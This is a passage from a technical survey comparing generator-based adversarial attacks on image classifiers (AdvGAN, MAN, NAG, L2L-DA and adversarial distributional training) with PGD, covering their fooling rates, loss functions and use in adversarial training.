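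Xiao and colleagues also attacked the challenge's public model, whose weights anyone could download. AdvGAN lowered its accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% for PGD. This gap may overstate AdvGAN's advantage, because the PGD figure is what one would expect from a single run. Mądry and colleagues measured 91.8% on their own MNIST network after one run of 100 steps and 89.3% after 20 restarts.

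After the contest, MadryLab released the secret weights and opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks. These are some of its entries:

| Attack | Submitted | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run of 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 50 restarts of 100 steps | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Gradient attack on the best target label | May 2018 | 88.85% |
| MultiTargeted | August 2019 | 88.36% |
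| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| PGD with output-diversified starts | February 2020 | 88.13% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

AdvGAN is not on this second leaderboard, and its 88.93% was measured on a model with different weights, so the comparison is only approximate. But all twelve attacks submitted after the opening entries scored below 88.93%. AdvGAN was a strong attack for 2017, but it probably led PGD with restarts by less than one point, and gradient attacks with better starting points and targets later overtook it.

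### One network for every target class

Neither an ATN nor AdvGAN takes a random input, so each trained network gives one noise pattern per image. *AdvGAN++* (2019) feeds the generator the classifier's internal features and reports a higher success rate than AdvGAN, but the image also determines those features. To get variety, an attacker has to train more networks or change the target class. Baluja and Fischer passed 1,000 digits through all ten of their MNIST networks, one per target class, and all ten succeeded on 283 of the digits.

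With one network per target class, ImageNet would require 1,000 networks. Han, Dong and colleagues (2019) avoided this in *Once a MAN* by making the target class an input to a single network. Their Multi-target Adversarial Network (MAN) encodes the image as feature maps and combines them with the target label. One version attaches the label as extra maps, and the other uses it to scale each existing map by a factor between 0 and 1. A decoder turns the result into the adversarial image. During training, each image gets a random target class. By Han and colleagues' count, MAN needs 280,000 training steps to cover ImageNet, compared with 120 million for 1,000 separate networks.

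The single network still reached the requested class 98% to 99% of the time on the ImageNet classifiers used in training. However, Han and colleagues used a large noise budget, with a root-mean-square change of 10 brightness steps, while noise within the common budget of 8/255 can't exceed 8. Success also depended heavily on the design of the attacked classifier. Noise trained on VGG16 worked 54% to 67% of the time on the closely related VGG19 and at most 2.5% of the time on two ResNets.

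Sharing one network among targets may help attacks transfer to unseen models. On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues trained single-target and multi-target versions for the same number of steps. The multi-target version had a 67.7% success rate on an unseen VGG16, compared with 58.7% for the single-target version, and it also did better on two other unseen models. The researchers conjecture that competition between targets makes the network learn more general features.

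The MAN paper directly compares MAN's attacks only with those of other generators. Its tests of defences include an iterative gradient attack, MI-FGSM, which carries momentum from one step to the next and succeeded 99.4% of the time on an undefended ResNet-32. With a somewhat larger perturbation budget, MAN reached 98.9% to 99.3% on a ResNet-32, so there is no sign that it was the stronger white-box attack.

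Those defence tests do suggest that training on varied noise helps. Han and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier on noise from single-target generators and then tested it on MI-FGSM noise at their largest budget. Accuracy was 63.4% after training on noise for one target class, 73.9% with five classes and 79.1% with ten. Training on noise from a single MAN gave about 81%. But they computed the test noise on the classifier before fine-tuning, so a white-box attack on the fine-tuned one could have lowered accuracy much further.

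Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, supplied the missing comparison for a later generator of the same kind. They trained one network for eight target classes, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, and tested it on six ordinary classifiers it had never seen:

| Attack | Time per image | Success on surrogate | Success on unseen classifiers |
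|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack, 10 steps | 130 ms | 99.9% | 0.2–1.0% |
| Logit attack, 300 steps | 3,900 ms | 99.6% | 0.8–6.5% |
| Generator | 15 ms | 93.4% | 40.0–66.9% |

The gradient attacks were stronger on the surrogate but almost useless on other models. One likely reason the generator transferred better is that its noise contains features of the target class. When Yang and colleagues rescaled this noise to full brightness and fed it to three other classifiers without a photograph, the classifiers' average confidence in the target class was 0.35 to 0.46, compared with less than 0.01 for noise from the momentum attack. Gradient attacks have particular difficulty making an unseen model predict a chosen class, so the gap may be narrower when any wrong label will do.

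Yang and colleagues found that a generator's success rate fell as they gave it more target classes, and that similar classes interfered with each other. To cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they trained 20 generators, each on 50 dissimilar classes. These generators averaged a 29.1% success rate on the unseen classifiers.

An attacker who changes the target class gets only the choices that targeted PGD already offers. To produce a second noise pattern for the same image and the same wrong class, the attacker needs another trained network or a generator with a latent code.

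## NAG: many noise patterns that each work on most images

Mopuri and colleagues trained a generator, Network for Adversary Generation (NAG), to turn each latent code into a different universal noise pattern. An attacker can therefore prepare the noise before seeing the image. The noise is weaker than noise made for a single image, because each pattern has to work on thousands of images.

### Finding a single universal noise

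*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method that NAG was meant to beat. The method starts with zero noise and goes through the training images one at a time, skipping any image whose label the current noise already changes. For each remaining image, it computes the smallest extra noise that pushes the image over the classifier's decision boundary, adds it to the total and clips the total to the size limit. It makes further passes until the noise fools the classifier on a chosen share of the training images.

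Made using 10,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 10/255, this noise changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the 50,000 validation images, depending on the network. PGD needs a much smaller budget. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) notes that noise fitted to each image often does considerable damage to an ordinary ImageNet classifier at 2/255.

Each run of the iterative method gives one noise, and researchers disagree about how much the runs differ. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training images and got noises they called diverse, with normalised inner products that never exceeded 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Mopuri and colleagues describe the results of repeated runs as very close and show examples that look alike. Both descriptions can be right, because shifting a fine texture by a few pixels leaves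 it looking the same but may make it nearly perpendicular to the original. Rerunning the iterative method already gives different pixels, so NAG's variety has to be in how the noises look or what they do to the classifier.

### One training step

NAG's training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of 32 or 64 latent codes of ten numbers each.
2. Pass the codes through the generator to get one noise per code, within a budget of 10/255.
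3. Add the first noise to the first image of a batch, the second noise to the second image, and so on.
4. Shuffle the noises so that none keeps its place, and add them to the same clean images again. Every image now has two attacked versions.
5. Run the clean images and both attacked sets through the frozen classifier, compute the loss and update the generator.

The fooling loss for each image in the first attacked set is

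L_f = −log( 1 − q′_c )

Here c is the label that the classifier gives the clean image, and q′_c is the probability it assigns to that label after the noise is added. The loss is 4.6 when q′_c is 0.99 and about 0.1 when q′_c is 0.1.

This loss suits universal noise well because it focuses training on images where the noise does not yet fool the classifier. Its slope with respect to the raw score of class c is q′_c, which is large for those images and close to zero where the noise already works. Cross-entropy, the loss commonly used in PGD, has a slope of size 1 − q′_c, so it gives the strongest training signal on images where the noise already works.

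The diversity loss compares the two attacked versions of each image:

L_d = −Σₙ d( f(xₙ + δₙ), f(xₙ + δ′ₙ) )

δₙ is the first noise added to image n, and δ′ₙ is the one it receives after the shuffle. The function d is the cosine distance between the two vectors of class probabilities, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Using the same image for both noises matters, because the classifier's outputs on two different images would differ anyway. The total loss is L_f + λL_d, and Mopuri and colleagues set λ to 1 to give the two terms equal weight.

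Suppose noise A makes a classifier give a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.1 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0.1 for ship. The diversity reward then depends on what noise B does to the same photograph:

| Output under noise B (cat, dog, ship) | Label | Distance from A's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | Dog | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | Ship | 0.74 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Cat | 0.74 |

In the first row, B adds no diversity reward even if its pixels look completely different from A's. In the last row, B fails to fool the classifier but adds as much reward as if it had changed the label to ship. Training also applies the fooling loss to B on another image in the batch, which discourages such failures, but with a heavy weight on diversity, the reward could outweigh that loss.

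The loss also doesn't depend on how far apart the two latent codes are. Later generators changed this part of the design. L2L-DA divides the distance between outputs by the distance between codes, and the Attentive-Diversity Attack compares attention maps.

### Fooling rates

Mopuri and colleagues trained a separate generator for each of seven ImageNet networks, using 10,000 training images, and tested the noise on the 50,000 validation images. They report a mean fooling rate of 65.68% over all 49 pairs of training and test networks. The iterative method averaged 57.66%, but over only 36 pairs, because the older work did not include ResNet-50. On those 36 pairs NAG averages 66.9%, so its lead is about 9 percentage points rather than 8.

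Most of that lead comes from networks that the generator did not train on:

| Network used in training | NAG, same network | Iterative, same network | NAG, mean of five others | Iterative, mean of five others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94.1% | 93.7% | 60.3% | 50.4% |
| CaffeNet | 96.4% | 93.3% | 60.0% | 49.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 90.4% | 78.9% | 62.0% | 42.9% |
| VGG-16 | 77.6% | 78.3% | 64.2% | 62.4% |
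| VGG-19 | 83.8% | 77.8% | 71.2% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 87.2% | 84.0% | 58.0% | 47.1% |

The same-network figures for NAG are averages over 100 random codes, with standard deviations of 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. Nearly every code therefore produces a noise pattern that works.

The generator needs many training images to reach a high fooling rate. On ResNet-152, the rate was 61.54% with 1,000 images, 87.24% with 10,000 and 91.16% with 50,000. The mean rate on three other networks rose from 39.46% to 67.45% over the same range.

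Mopuri and colleagues also trained one generator against all seven networks at once. Its noise fooled them 73.7% to 86.9% of the time, averaging 80.1%, compared with an average of 88.0% for seven separate generators on their own networks. In a better test of transfer, they trained a generator on four networks and tested it on three others. Its noise fooled those three 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.2% to 71.3% for generators trained on a single network. The 71.3% figure, for the VGG-16 generator, looks too high, since the paper's main results imply about 64%.

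### How much variety the latent code adds

Mopuri and colleagues measured diversity by counting predicted labels. They added ten NAG noises to the validation images, averaged the ten distributions of VGG-F's predictions, and counted how many labels it took to cover 95% of the predictions. NAG's noises took 257 of the 1,000 labels, compared with 173 for the iterative method. A perfect classifier would need 950 labels on the clean images, so both counts are low.

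The count is only a rough guide to the latent code's influence, since a single noise can spread different images over many labels. If ten noises each gave every image the same label, with a different label for each noise, the count would be 10. A collapsed generator that always produced the same noise would have a count well over 200 if that noise spread the images evenly over 250 labels. A more direct measure would be how often two codes give the same image different wrong labels. The paper shows one photograph that gets four different labels from four noises, but it doesn't report a rate.

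Mopuri and colleagues credit the diversity loss for the higher count. They varied its weight on ResNet-50:

| Weight λ of the diversity loss | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.04% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.64% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.26% | 348 |

The diversity loss clearly affects the label count, and the last increase in its weight adds 33 labels but lowers the fooling rate by more than ten points. The experiment didn't include a weight of zero, so it can't show whether the generator would collapse without the loss. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018) also omitted this test in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*. They trained a similar generator with both losses on synthetic images made from the classifier itself, and counted 212 labels on VGG-F.

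Hayes and Danezis (2017) come closest to the missing test in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*. Their generator takes a latent code of 100 random numbers and has no diversity loss, yet it did not collapse completely. During training, they compared the outputs for pairs of codes using a structural similarity index, on which identical images score 1. The score never rose above 0.8, though they still describe the similarity as high. Varying the code also barely weakened the attack. On three CIFAR-10 classifiers, the error rate differed by at most one percentage point from that of a generator trained on one fixed code. The diversity loss may therefore increase variety without being necessary to prevent total collapse, but this generator and NAG's differ in too many other ways to be sure.

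Hayes and Danezis also tried and failed to reproduce NAG's results. They did not have its code, which Mopuri and colleagues have since released. Both papers reported results for two of the same ImageNet networks, and each paper's generator did better on one of them.

As further evidence, Mopuri and colleagues ran an interpolation test on ResNet-152. They picked ten points on the line between two random codes and generated a noise from each. The patterns changed smoothly, which shows visible variety, and the fooling rate stayed high. But every point between two codes is a code that could have come up in training, so the steady fooling rate mostly confirms that random codes work. Each code also has only ten numbers, so the generated noises form at most a ten-dimensional surface in a space of 150,528 pixel values. That is far less than the full distribution of universal noise that the paper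 aims to model.

### Plain gradient steps over many images

NAG's rival in these tests was the 2016 iterative method, which is a weak stand-in for PGD. Shafahi and colleagues adapted PGD to universal noise more directly. They keep one noise for all images and update it on one batch after another:

new δ = Π( δ + α · sign( batch average of ∇L( f(x + δ), y ) ) )

They also cap each image's cross-entropy loss. Without the cap, one badly misclassified image could dominate the average while the noise failed on the rest. The method found universal noise 13 times as fast as the 2016 method did.

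Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, ran it with NAG's budget and the same numbers of training and test images. The table sets their results beside NAG's and those of DM-UAP, a stronger gradient method that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, introduced:

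| Network attacked | NAG | Plain gradient steps | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet (NAG) or AlexNet (others) | 96.44% | 95.97% | 97.19% |
| GoogLeNet | 90.37% | 90.70% | 93.28% |
| VGG-16 | 77.57% | 93.45% | 98.43% |
| VGG-19 | 83.78% | 92.94% | 97.81% |
| ResNet-152 | 87.24% | 90.75% | 92.90% |
| Average | 87.08% | 92.76% | 95.92% |

Plain gradient steps beat NAG on four of the five networks. The gap is largest on VGG-16, and picking the best of many NAG noises would not close it, since a noise three standard deviations above the average there would reach only 85.9%.

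Transfer is harder to judge. If AlexNet and CaffeNet count as the same network, the two papers share 20 pairs of different networks, on which NAG averages 62.4% and plain gradient steps average 56.1%. But Liu and colleagues' test was probably harder, because the iterative method averages 41.9% on those pairs in their rerun and 51.2% in its original test. Plain gradient steps beat the iterative method's rerun average by about 14 points, and NAG beats its original average by about 11. This evidence is weak, but it gives no reason to think that NAG's noise transfers better.

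Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) made a more controlled comparison in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, using the same set of losses to train generators and to optimise noises directly. They found no significant difference in fooling rate between the two approaches, and the choice of loss mattered more. For attacks that accept any wrong label, the best loss overall was a simple one that pushes the classifier's raw scores on the attacked image away from those on the clean image.

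NAG's remaining advantage is speed when many noises are needed. Zhang and colleagues report that plain gradient steps took 28 minutes to make one universal noise for VGG-16. At that rate, 100 noises would take nearly two days, whereas a trained generator produces them almost instantly.

### Training classifiers on universal noise

A large supply of varied noise could be useful for adversarial training, which Mopuri and colleagues give as a reason to build NAG. They did not test this, and results from similar methods are discouraging. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu retrained a classifier on an equal mix of clean images and images with their generator's noise. The generator's success rate fell from 75.28% to 62.51%, but a new generator trained against the retrained classifier reached 68.72%, and further rounds did not make the classifier significantly more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had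 retrained VGG-F with a pool of ten fixed noises, and a newly computed noise still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%.

Shafahi and colleagues had much more success with a single noise that they updated at every training step. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their classifier kept 91.8% accuracy under universal noise, compared with 9.2% for an undefended one. CIFAR-10 is an easier setting than ImageNet, but the contrast suggests that keeping the noise up to date matters more than having many patterns. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) also found, when training classifiers on universally perturbed images, that increasing the number of distinct noises improved generalisation only marginally.

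### Universal attacks since NAG

Later gradient methods improved mainly by changing how they combine gradients from different images. Liu and colleagues noticed that taking the sign of each batch's gradient discards its size, which can matter. If one batch gives a pixel a gradient of −0.01 and the next gives it 1.00, the two signs cancel, although the gradients sum to 0.99. Their method sums the gradients from several small batches before taking the sign, and it averaged 95.93% on the five networks.

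DM-UAP also makes the training task harder. Before each update of the noise, it slightly adjusts a copy of the classifier, and then the images, to make the copy more confident in the original labels. This helps most when images are scarce. With 500 training images, DM-UAP fooled ResNet-152 83.92% of the time, compared with 18.87% for plain gradient steps. NAG reached only 61.54% with 1,000 images. DM-UAP's advantage largely disappears against DiffPure, a defence that adds random noise to an image and then cleans the image with a diffusion model. Against this defence, DM-UAP averaged 39.7% and plain gradient steps 37.8%.

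These averages are close to the maximum, but the five networks date from 2012 to 2015. Recent work assumes attackers with less information or targets newer kinds of model. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) needs no training images because it draws samples from the noise itself. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary search without gradients and reports smaller and more effective noise than earlier evolutionary methods. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines universal image noise with a replacement word that the attacker uses in every text. *LAMP* (2026) attacks models that take several images together with text. Against one defence it succeeded 70.23% of the time, compared with 56.33% for a 2025 attack.

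Universal noise is still less effective than noise optimised for each image. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026), one noise pattern confined to a band of the image made a detector accept about 35% of synthetic images as real, and noise optimised for each image fooled it more often.

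## L2L-DA: a generator that takes several random steps

Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced L2L-DA in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, mainly as a way to train robust classifiers. It follows L2L ("learning to learn"), in which Jiang and colleagues replaced PGD with a network inside adversarial training. L2L-DA's generator takes the image, the classifier's loss gradient and a latent code, and runs ten times on each image. NAG's generator receives neither the image nor the gradient, so it can't fit its noise to either.

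### L2L: a network in place of PGD

Jiang and colleagues train an attacker network and a classifier together. In the version that uses gradients, each training step goes as follows:

1. The classifier processes a batch of clean images, and a backward pass gives the loss gradient at each image.
2. The attacker network takes each image with its gradient and outputs noise within the budget.
3. The classifier processes the noisy images. The attacker's weights change to raise the resulting loss, and the classifier's weights change to lower it.

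A two-step version computes a second gradient at the noisy image and runs the same attacker network again. An image-only version skips the gradient altogether. Jiang and colleagues tested all three on CIFAR-10 and the two gradient versions on CIFAR-100, with a budget of about 8/255:

| Dataset | Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Under 20 steps of PGD | Under 100 steps of PGD | Seconds per epoch |
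|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | – | 1,311 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2L, image only | 94.53% | 0.01% | – | 294 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2L, one gradient step | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 618 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2L, two gradient steps | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 805 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 62.68% | 23.75% | 22.06% | 1,355 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2L, one gradient step | 62.18% | 28.67% | 26.69% | 623 |
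| CIFAR-100 | L2L, two gradient steps | 60.95% | 31.03% | 29.75% | 825 |

Training against the image-only attacker produced a classifier with no robustness. Jiang and colleagues report that training was very unstable without the gradient. This is probably because the classifier changes after every batch, and an image-only attacker can adapt only by updating its own weights. An attacker that also receives the gradient gets direct information about the current classifier.

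On CIFAR-10, the gradient versions train in 47% and 61% of the time PGD training takes. They need one or two gradients per image to make the noise, compared with ten for PGD training. Training time falls by less than the number of gradients because L2L also has to run and train the attacker network.

The accuracy gains are more convincing on CIFAR-100, where Jiang and colleagues trained both the L2L-DA and the PGD classifiers themselves. For CIFAR-10, they copied the PGD classifier's accuracy from Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, the two-step version of L2L-DA was 7.7 points more accurate than the PGD classifier under a 100-step PGD attack.

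Other results in the same paper suggest that PGD was too weak a test for some of these classifiers. With a slimmer attacker network, the one-step CIFAR-10 classifier kept 53.02% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but only 42.72% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Jiang and colleagues also combined L2L with adversarial interpolation training, which computes noise from pairs of images and softens the labels, and reported 79.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD. The PGD test almost certainly missed a lot of harmful noise, because today's best result under AutoAttack is only about 74% or 75%, even with far more training data.

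### Ten steps, each with new random numbers

The L2L attacker is deterministic, so one image and one classifier give one noise. Jang and colleagues made their generator "recursive and stochastic": it takes several steps, and chance affects each of them. Its update rule is

new δ = Π( δ + α · g( x + δ, ∇ₓL( f(x + δ), y ), z ) )

where g is the generator and z is a latent code that the attacker draws afresh at each step. The only change from PGD is that g replaces the sign function:

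| | PGD | L2L-DA |
|---|---|---|
| Input to each step | Gradient at the current image | Current image, its gradient and a new latent code |
| Rule for the step | Sign of the gradient | Output of a trained network |
| Change to each pixel | The same size for all | Can differ from pixel to pixel |
| Source of variety | Random starting point | New latent code at every step |
| Return to the budget | Projection | Projection |
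| Gradients needed for ten steps | Ten | Ten |

L2L-DA therefore loses most of the computational advantage that usually justifies using a generator. It needs as many classifier gradients as PGD with the same number of steps, and it also has to run the generator.

In the two-pixel example from the first section, PGD with steps of 0.04 always ends at the corner (−0.10, 0.10). Suppose three random codes make an L2L-DA generator output (−1, 0.2), (−0.9, −0.3) and (−0.8, 0.6). Multiplying these outputs by 0.04 and adding them gives (−0.108, 0.020), which the projection clips to (−0.10, 0.020). The score there is −0.02, so the attack succeeds. Other codes could lead to other points in the successful triangle.

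The generator could also imitate PGD closely by outputting the sign of the gradient it receives and ignoring its other inputs. A well-trained generator should therefore be able to match PGD's strength. If it doesn't, the cause is its training or the other objectives in its loss.

The released code of Jang and colleagues uses ten steps, latent codes of eight numbers and a step size of 0.25. The step size is probably a fraction of the budget, since *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (Xiong and Hsieh, 2020) sets PGD's steps to ε/4 and cites L2L-DA for that choice. Ten such steps can move a pixel by up to 2.5ε, enough to cross its whole permitted range.

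### A reward for using the latent code

Nothing in the update rule makes the generator use z. If training rewarded only a high loss, the generator could ignore the code and collapse. Jang and colleagues add a diversity loss from earlier work on image generators, where the same problem appears as a network that draws one picture however its random input changes. It rewards the ratio

distance between two noises / distance between their latent codes

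for two noises made for the same image. A generator that ignores its code produces the same noise both times. The top of the fraction is then zero, and so is the ratio, however far apart the codes are.

Suppose the two codes are (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.1). They differ by 0.3 and 0.4, so the straight-line distance between them is 0.5. Let the first code give the corner noise (−0.10, 0.10), and take the loss on the two-pixel classifier to be minus the score. The generator tries to maximise the average loss of the two noises plus λ times the ratio, where λ is the diversity weight. The released code sets λ to 0.02 for MNIST and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The table shows the total for three possible second noises:

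| Second noise | Its score | Distance from first noise | Ratio | Total, λ = 0.02 | Total, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.10, 0.10) | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| (−0.10, 0.05) | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.125 |
| (−0.10, −0.10) | +0.10 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.008 | 0.200 |

With the small weight, the generator does best by collapsing onto the corner, and with the large weight, it does best with the third noise, which doesn't fool the classifier at all. Getting two different noises that both fool the classifier would require a weight between these two. The actual weights can't be judged from this example, because distances between noises depend on the budget and the number of pixels, and both differ between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

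Dividing by the distance between codes prevents the generator from getting a large reward just because two codes are far apart. If the codes in the example were 2 apart instead of 0.5, the same noises would get a quarter of the reward. The generator therefore has to vary its noise in response to small changes in the code as well as large ones.

Rewarding a high ratio doesn't guarantee a wide range of noises, though. For example, if the code is a single number drawn evenly between −1 and 1, a generator that moves steadily from noise A to noise B as the code rises has an average ratio of 0.5 times the distance between A and B. A generator that makes only two noises, A for every negative code and B for every positive code, has a higher average of 0.69 times that distance, because pairs of codes just either side of zero have very high ratios.

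The ratio also compares pixels, whereas NAG's diversity loss compares the classifier's outputs. Two noises can therefore have a high ratio even if they affect the classifier in exactly the same way.

### How robust the resulting classifiers are

Jang and colleagues report that classifiers trained with L2L-DA resisted white-box and black-box attacks better than the alternatives they tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* lists their accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 78.91% on clean images, 45.77% under FGSM, 39.69% under ten steps of PGD, 38.39% under 100 steps of PGD, and 37.75% under 100 steps of the Carlini and Wagner attack.

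Baytaş and Deb concluded in *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) that L2L-DA fell short of the best methods in both clean and robust accuracy. Their table only weakly supports this, because the classifiers differ in size. The L2L-DA code trains a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, while L2L's 52.12% comes from a much larger wide residual network. Baytaş and Deb also write that L2L-DA improved on L2L's robustness, but in their table it scores nearly 14 points lower than L2L under 100 steps of PGD. Some of the figures for competing methods are also doubtful. The highest, 73.00% for adversarial interpolation training, is well above the 59.53% that the best RobustBench entry from 2019 scores under AutoAttack.

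According to a note in the released code, Jang and colleagues stopped training early "based on its test performance", so they used the test images to choose which version of the classifier to report. This makes the reported accuracy somewhat too high. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 40%, each measurement has a standard error of about half a point, so picking the best of several similar versions might add a point at most. If robust accuracy did peak and then decline, choosing the version with separate validation images would have kept most of the gain from stopping early without this bias. The bias matters for narrow wins over other defences, but it can't explain differences of five or ten points.

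Xiong and Hsieh made a fairer comparison by running the L2L-DA code, with its recommended settings, on the same classifiers as PGD training. They also tested their own learned attack, a small recurrent network. They trained each classifier five times and reported the lowest accuracy. The robust accuracies below are the lowest under any of their attacks:

| Classifier | Measure | PGD training | L2L-DA | Recurrent network |
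|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four layers | Clean | 99.17% | 98.76% | 99.20% |
| MNIST, four layers | Robust | 94.28% | 93.16% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Clean | 81.11% | 77.47% | 81.22% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Robust | 40.75% | 34.27% | 42.89% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Clean | 86.28% | 85.30% | 85.92% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Robust | 45.13% | 44.19% | 45.98% |

L2L-DA did worse than ordinary PGD training in every row. Xiong and Hsieh were promoting a rival method, and settings that suited a ResNet-20 may not suit VGG-16, where the gap is largest. The Wide ResNet result, about one point behind PGD training, is probably closer to what L2L-DA can do. They did not test with AutoAttack, which would probably lower all these figures.

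Transfer attacks gave a similar ranking, with L2L-DA scoring lower because its clean accuracy was lower. Xiong and Hsieh built noise on surrogates with the same VGG-16 design as the victims but different random initial weights. With noise from an undefended surrogate, the PGD-trained victim had 79.94% accuracy and the L2L-DA victim 76.37%, each about one point below its clean accuracy. With noise from an adversarially trained surrogate, they had 62.57% and 60.32%, which were 18.5 and 17.2 points below clean accuracy.

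L2L-DA was also slow. Its generator has 500,944 weights, and one training epoch took 1,972 seconds, compared with 269 for the recurrent network. Xiong and Hsieh say that training with their recurrent network takes roughly twice as long as PGD training, so L2L-DA would take about 15 times as long. L2L saved time by replacing ten PGD steps with one or two learned steps, but L2L-DA uses ten steps again.

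### The generator as an attack

Xiong and Hsieh also used the L2L-DA generator to attack finished classifiers. This table gives the accuracy left by each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Classifier | Trained with | L2L-DA, 10 steps | PGD, 10 steps | Recurrent network, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four layers | PGD | 95.83% | 94.89% | 94.39% | 94.28% |
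| MNIST, four layers | L2L-DA | 95.28% | 94.73% | 93.16% | 93.22% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | PGD | 43.55% | 42.32% | 41.07% | 40.75% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | L2L-DA | 36.27% | 35.49% | 34.54% | 34.27% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | PGD | 48.46% | 46.64% | 45.41% | 45.13% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | L2L-DA | 47.16% | 45.47% | 44.54% | 44.35% |

The L2L-DA generator was weaker than ten steps of PGD in all six rows and on the other 12 classifiers that Xiong and Hsieh tested. On classifiers with some form of adversarial training, the gap was 0.25 to 2.5 points.

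The test may have put the generator at a disadvantage. L2L-DA's released code fine-tunes the generator on the finished classifier for up to 48,000 steps before attacking, and Xiong and Hsieh don't mention doing this. But the generator also lost on classifiers that had trained alongside a generator of the same kind. Xiong and Hsieh also don't mention making repeated attempts per image, so the test may not measure the benefit of varied noise. Comparing 20 runs of L2L-DA with 20 random restarts of PGD on each image would test the latent code better.

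Other learned attacks did better. Jiang and colleagues' two-step attacker reduced accuracy to 52.71% on the CIFAR-10 classifier it had trained against throughout, compared with 54.32% for 20 steps of PGD and 52.12% for 100. This result doesn't show how the attacker would do against other classifiers. Xiong and Hsieh's recurrent network beat ten steps of PGD on every classifier in the table, including those trained by other methods.

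The recurrent network has only 120 weights and no random input. It handles each pixel separately and never sees the image, only the pixel's gradient at each step and a memory of ten numbers that carries information about earlier gradients. Its update is

h_new = tanh( U·gradient + W·h ), change to the pixel = tanh( V·h )

where h is the memory and U, W and V hold the weights. Xiong and Hsieh left out the constant terms that such networks usually have. With them, the network would keep moving a pixel even after its gradient had fallen to zero, and so push the noise away from a peak it had already found. With 40 steps, the attack left 40.70% accuracy on the PGD-trained VGG-16, about the same as 100 steps of PGD.

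Much of this advantage may come from better step sizes. In a separate MNIST test, Xiong and Hsieh kept PGD's direction but searched for a good step size each time, which lowered a classifier's accuracy from 87.33% to 86.09%. AutoAttack's APGD also adapts its step size and needs no training. Xiong and Hsieh attribute L2L-DA's weakness to its generator, which has many weights to train and no memory of earlier steps. Their experiments don't show how much of the weakness comes instead from the diversity loss, which rewards the generator for moving away from the strongest noise.

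Later work on adversarial training also used networks to guide gradient attacks. *LAS-AT* (Jia, 2022) trained a network to choose an attack strategy for each image, instead of using one fixed strategy for the whole training set.

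## Adversarial distributional training: rewarding spread with an entropy term

L2L-DA rewards its generator for producing noises that are far apart, but Jang and colleagues had no theory of which mix of noises it should produce. In adversarial distributional training (ADT), Dong and colleagues define the mix they want for each image as the probability distribution over the noises in the budget that is hardest for the classifier, and they train against it. They also attacked the same five classifiers with PGD and with two generators, which makes their study one of the most direct comparisons of the two approaches.

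### Why the best distribution shrinks to a point

Ordinary adversarial training searches for the single noise with the highest loss. ADT replaces that noise with a distribution p, and the loss with an average:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over p of E_p[ L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ] ]

E_p is the average over noises δ drawn from p, and p can only produce noises within the budget. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which p always produces the same noise.

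Without an entropy term, no distribution p has a higher average loss than one that always produces the worst permitted noise. Let M be the loss that this noise reaches. Every draw from p has a loss of at most M, so the average is also at most M, and it is lower if p sometimes produces a weaker noise. The best distribution therefore puts all its probability on a single noise, unless several tie for the highest loss.

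This happens even if the weaker noises also fool the classifier. In the two-pixel example, every draw from a uniform distribution over the successful triangle flips the label. If the loss is minus the score, the losses at the triangle's corners are 0, 0.10 and 0, so the average loss is 0.033. Always choosing the corner (−0.10, 0.10) gives a loss of 0.10.

### The entropy term

To keep the distribution spread out, Dong and colleagues add its entropy to the attacker's objective:

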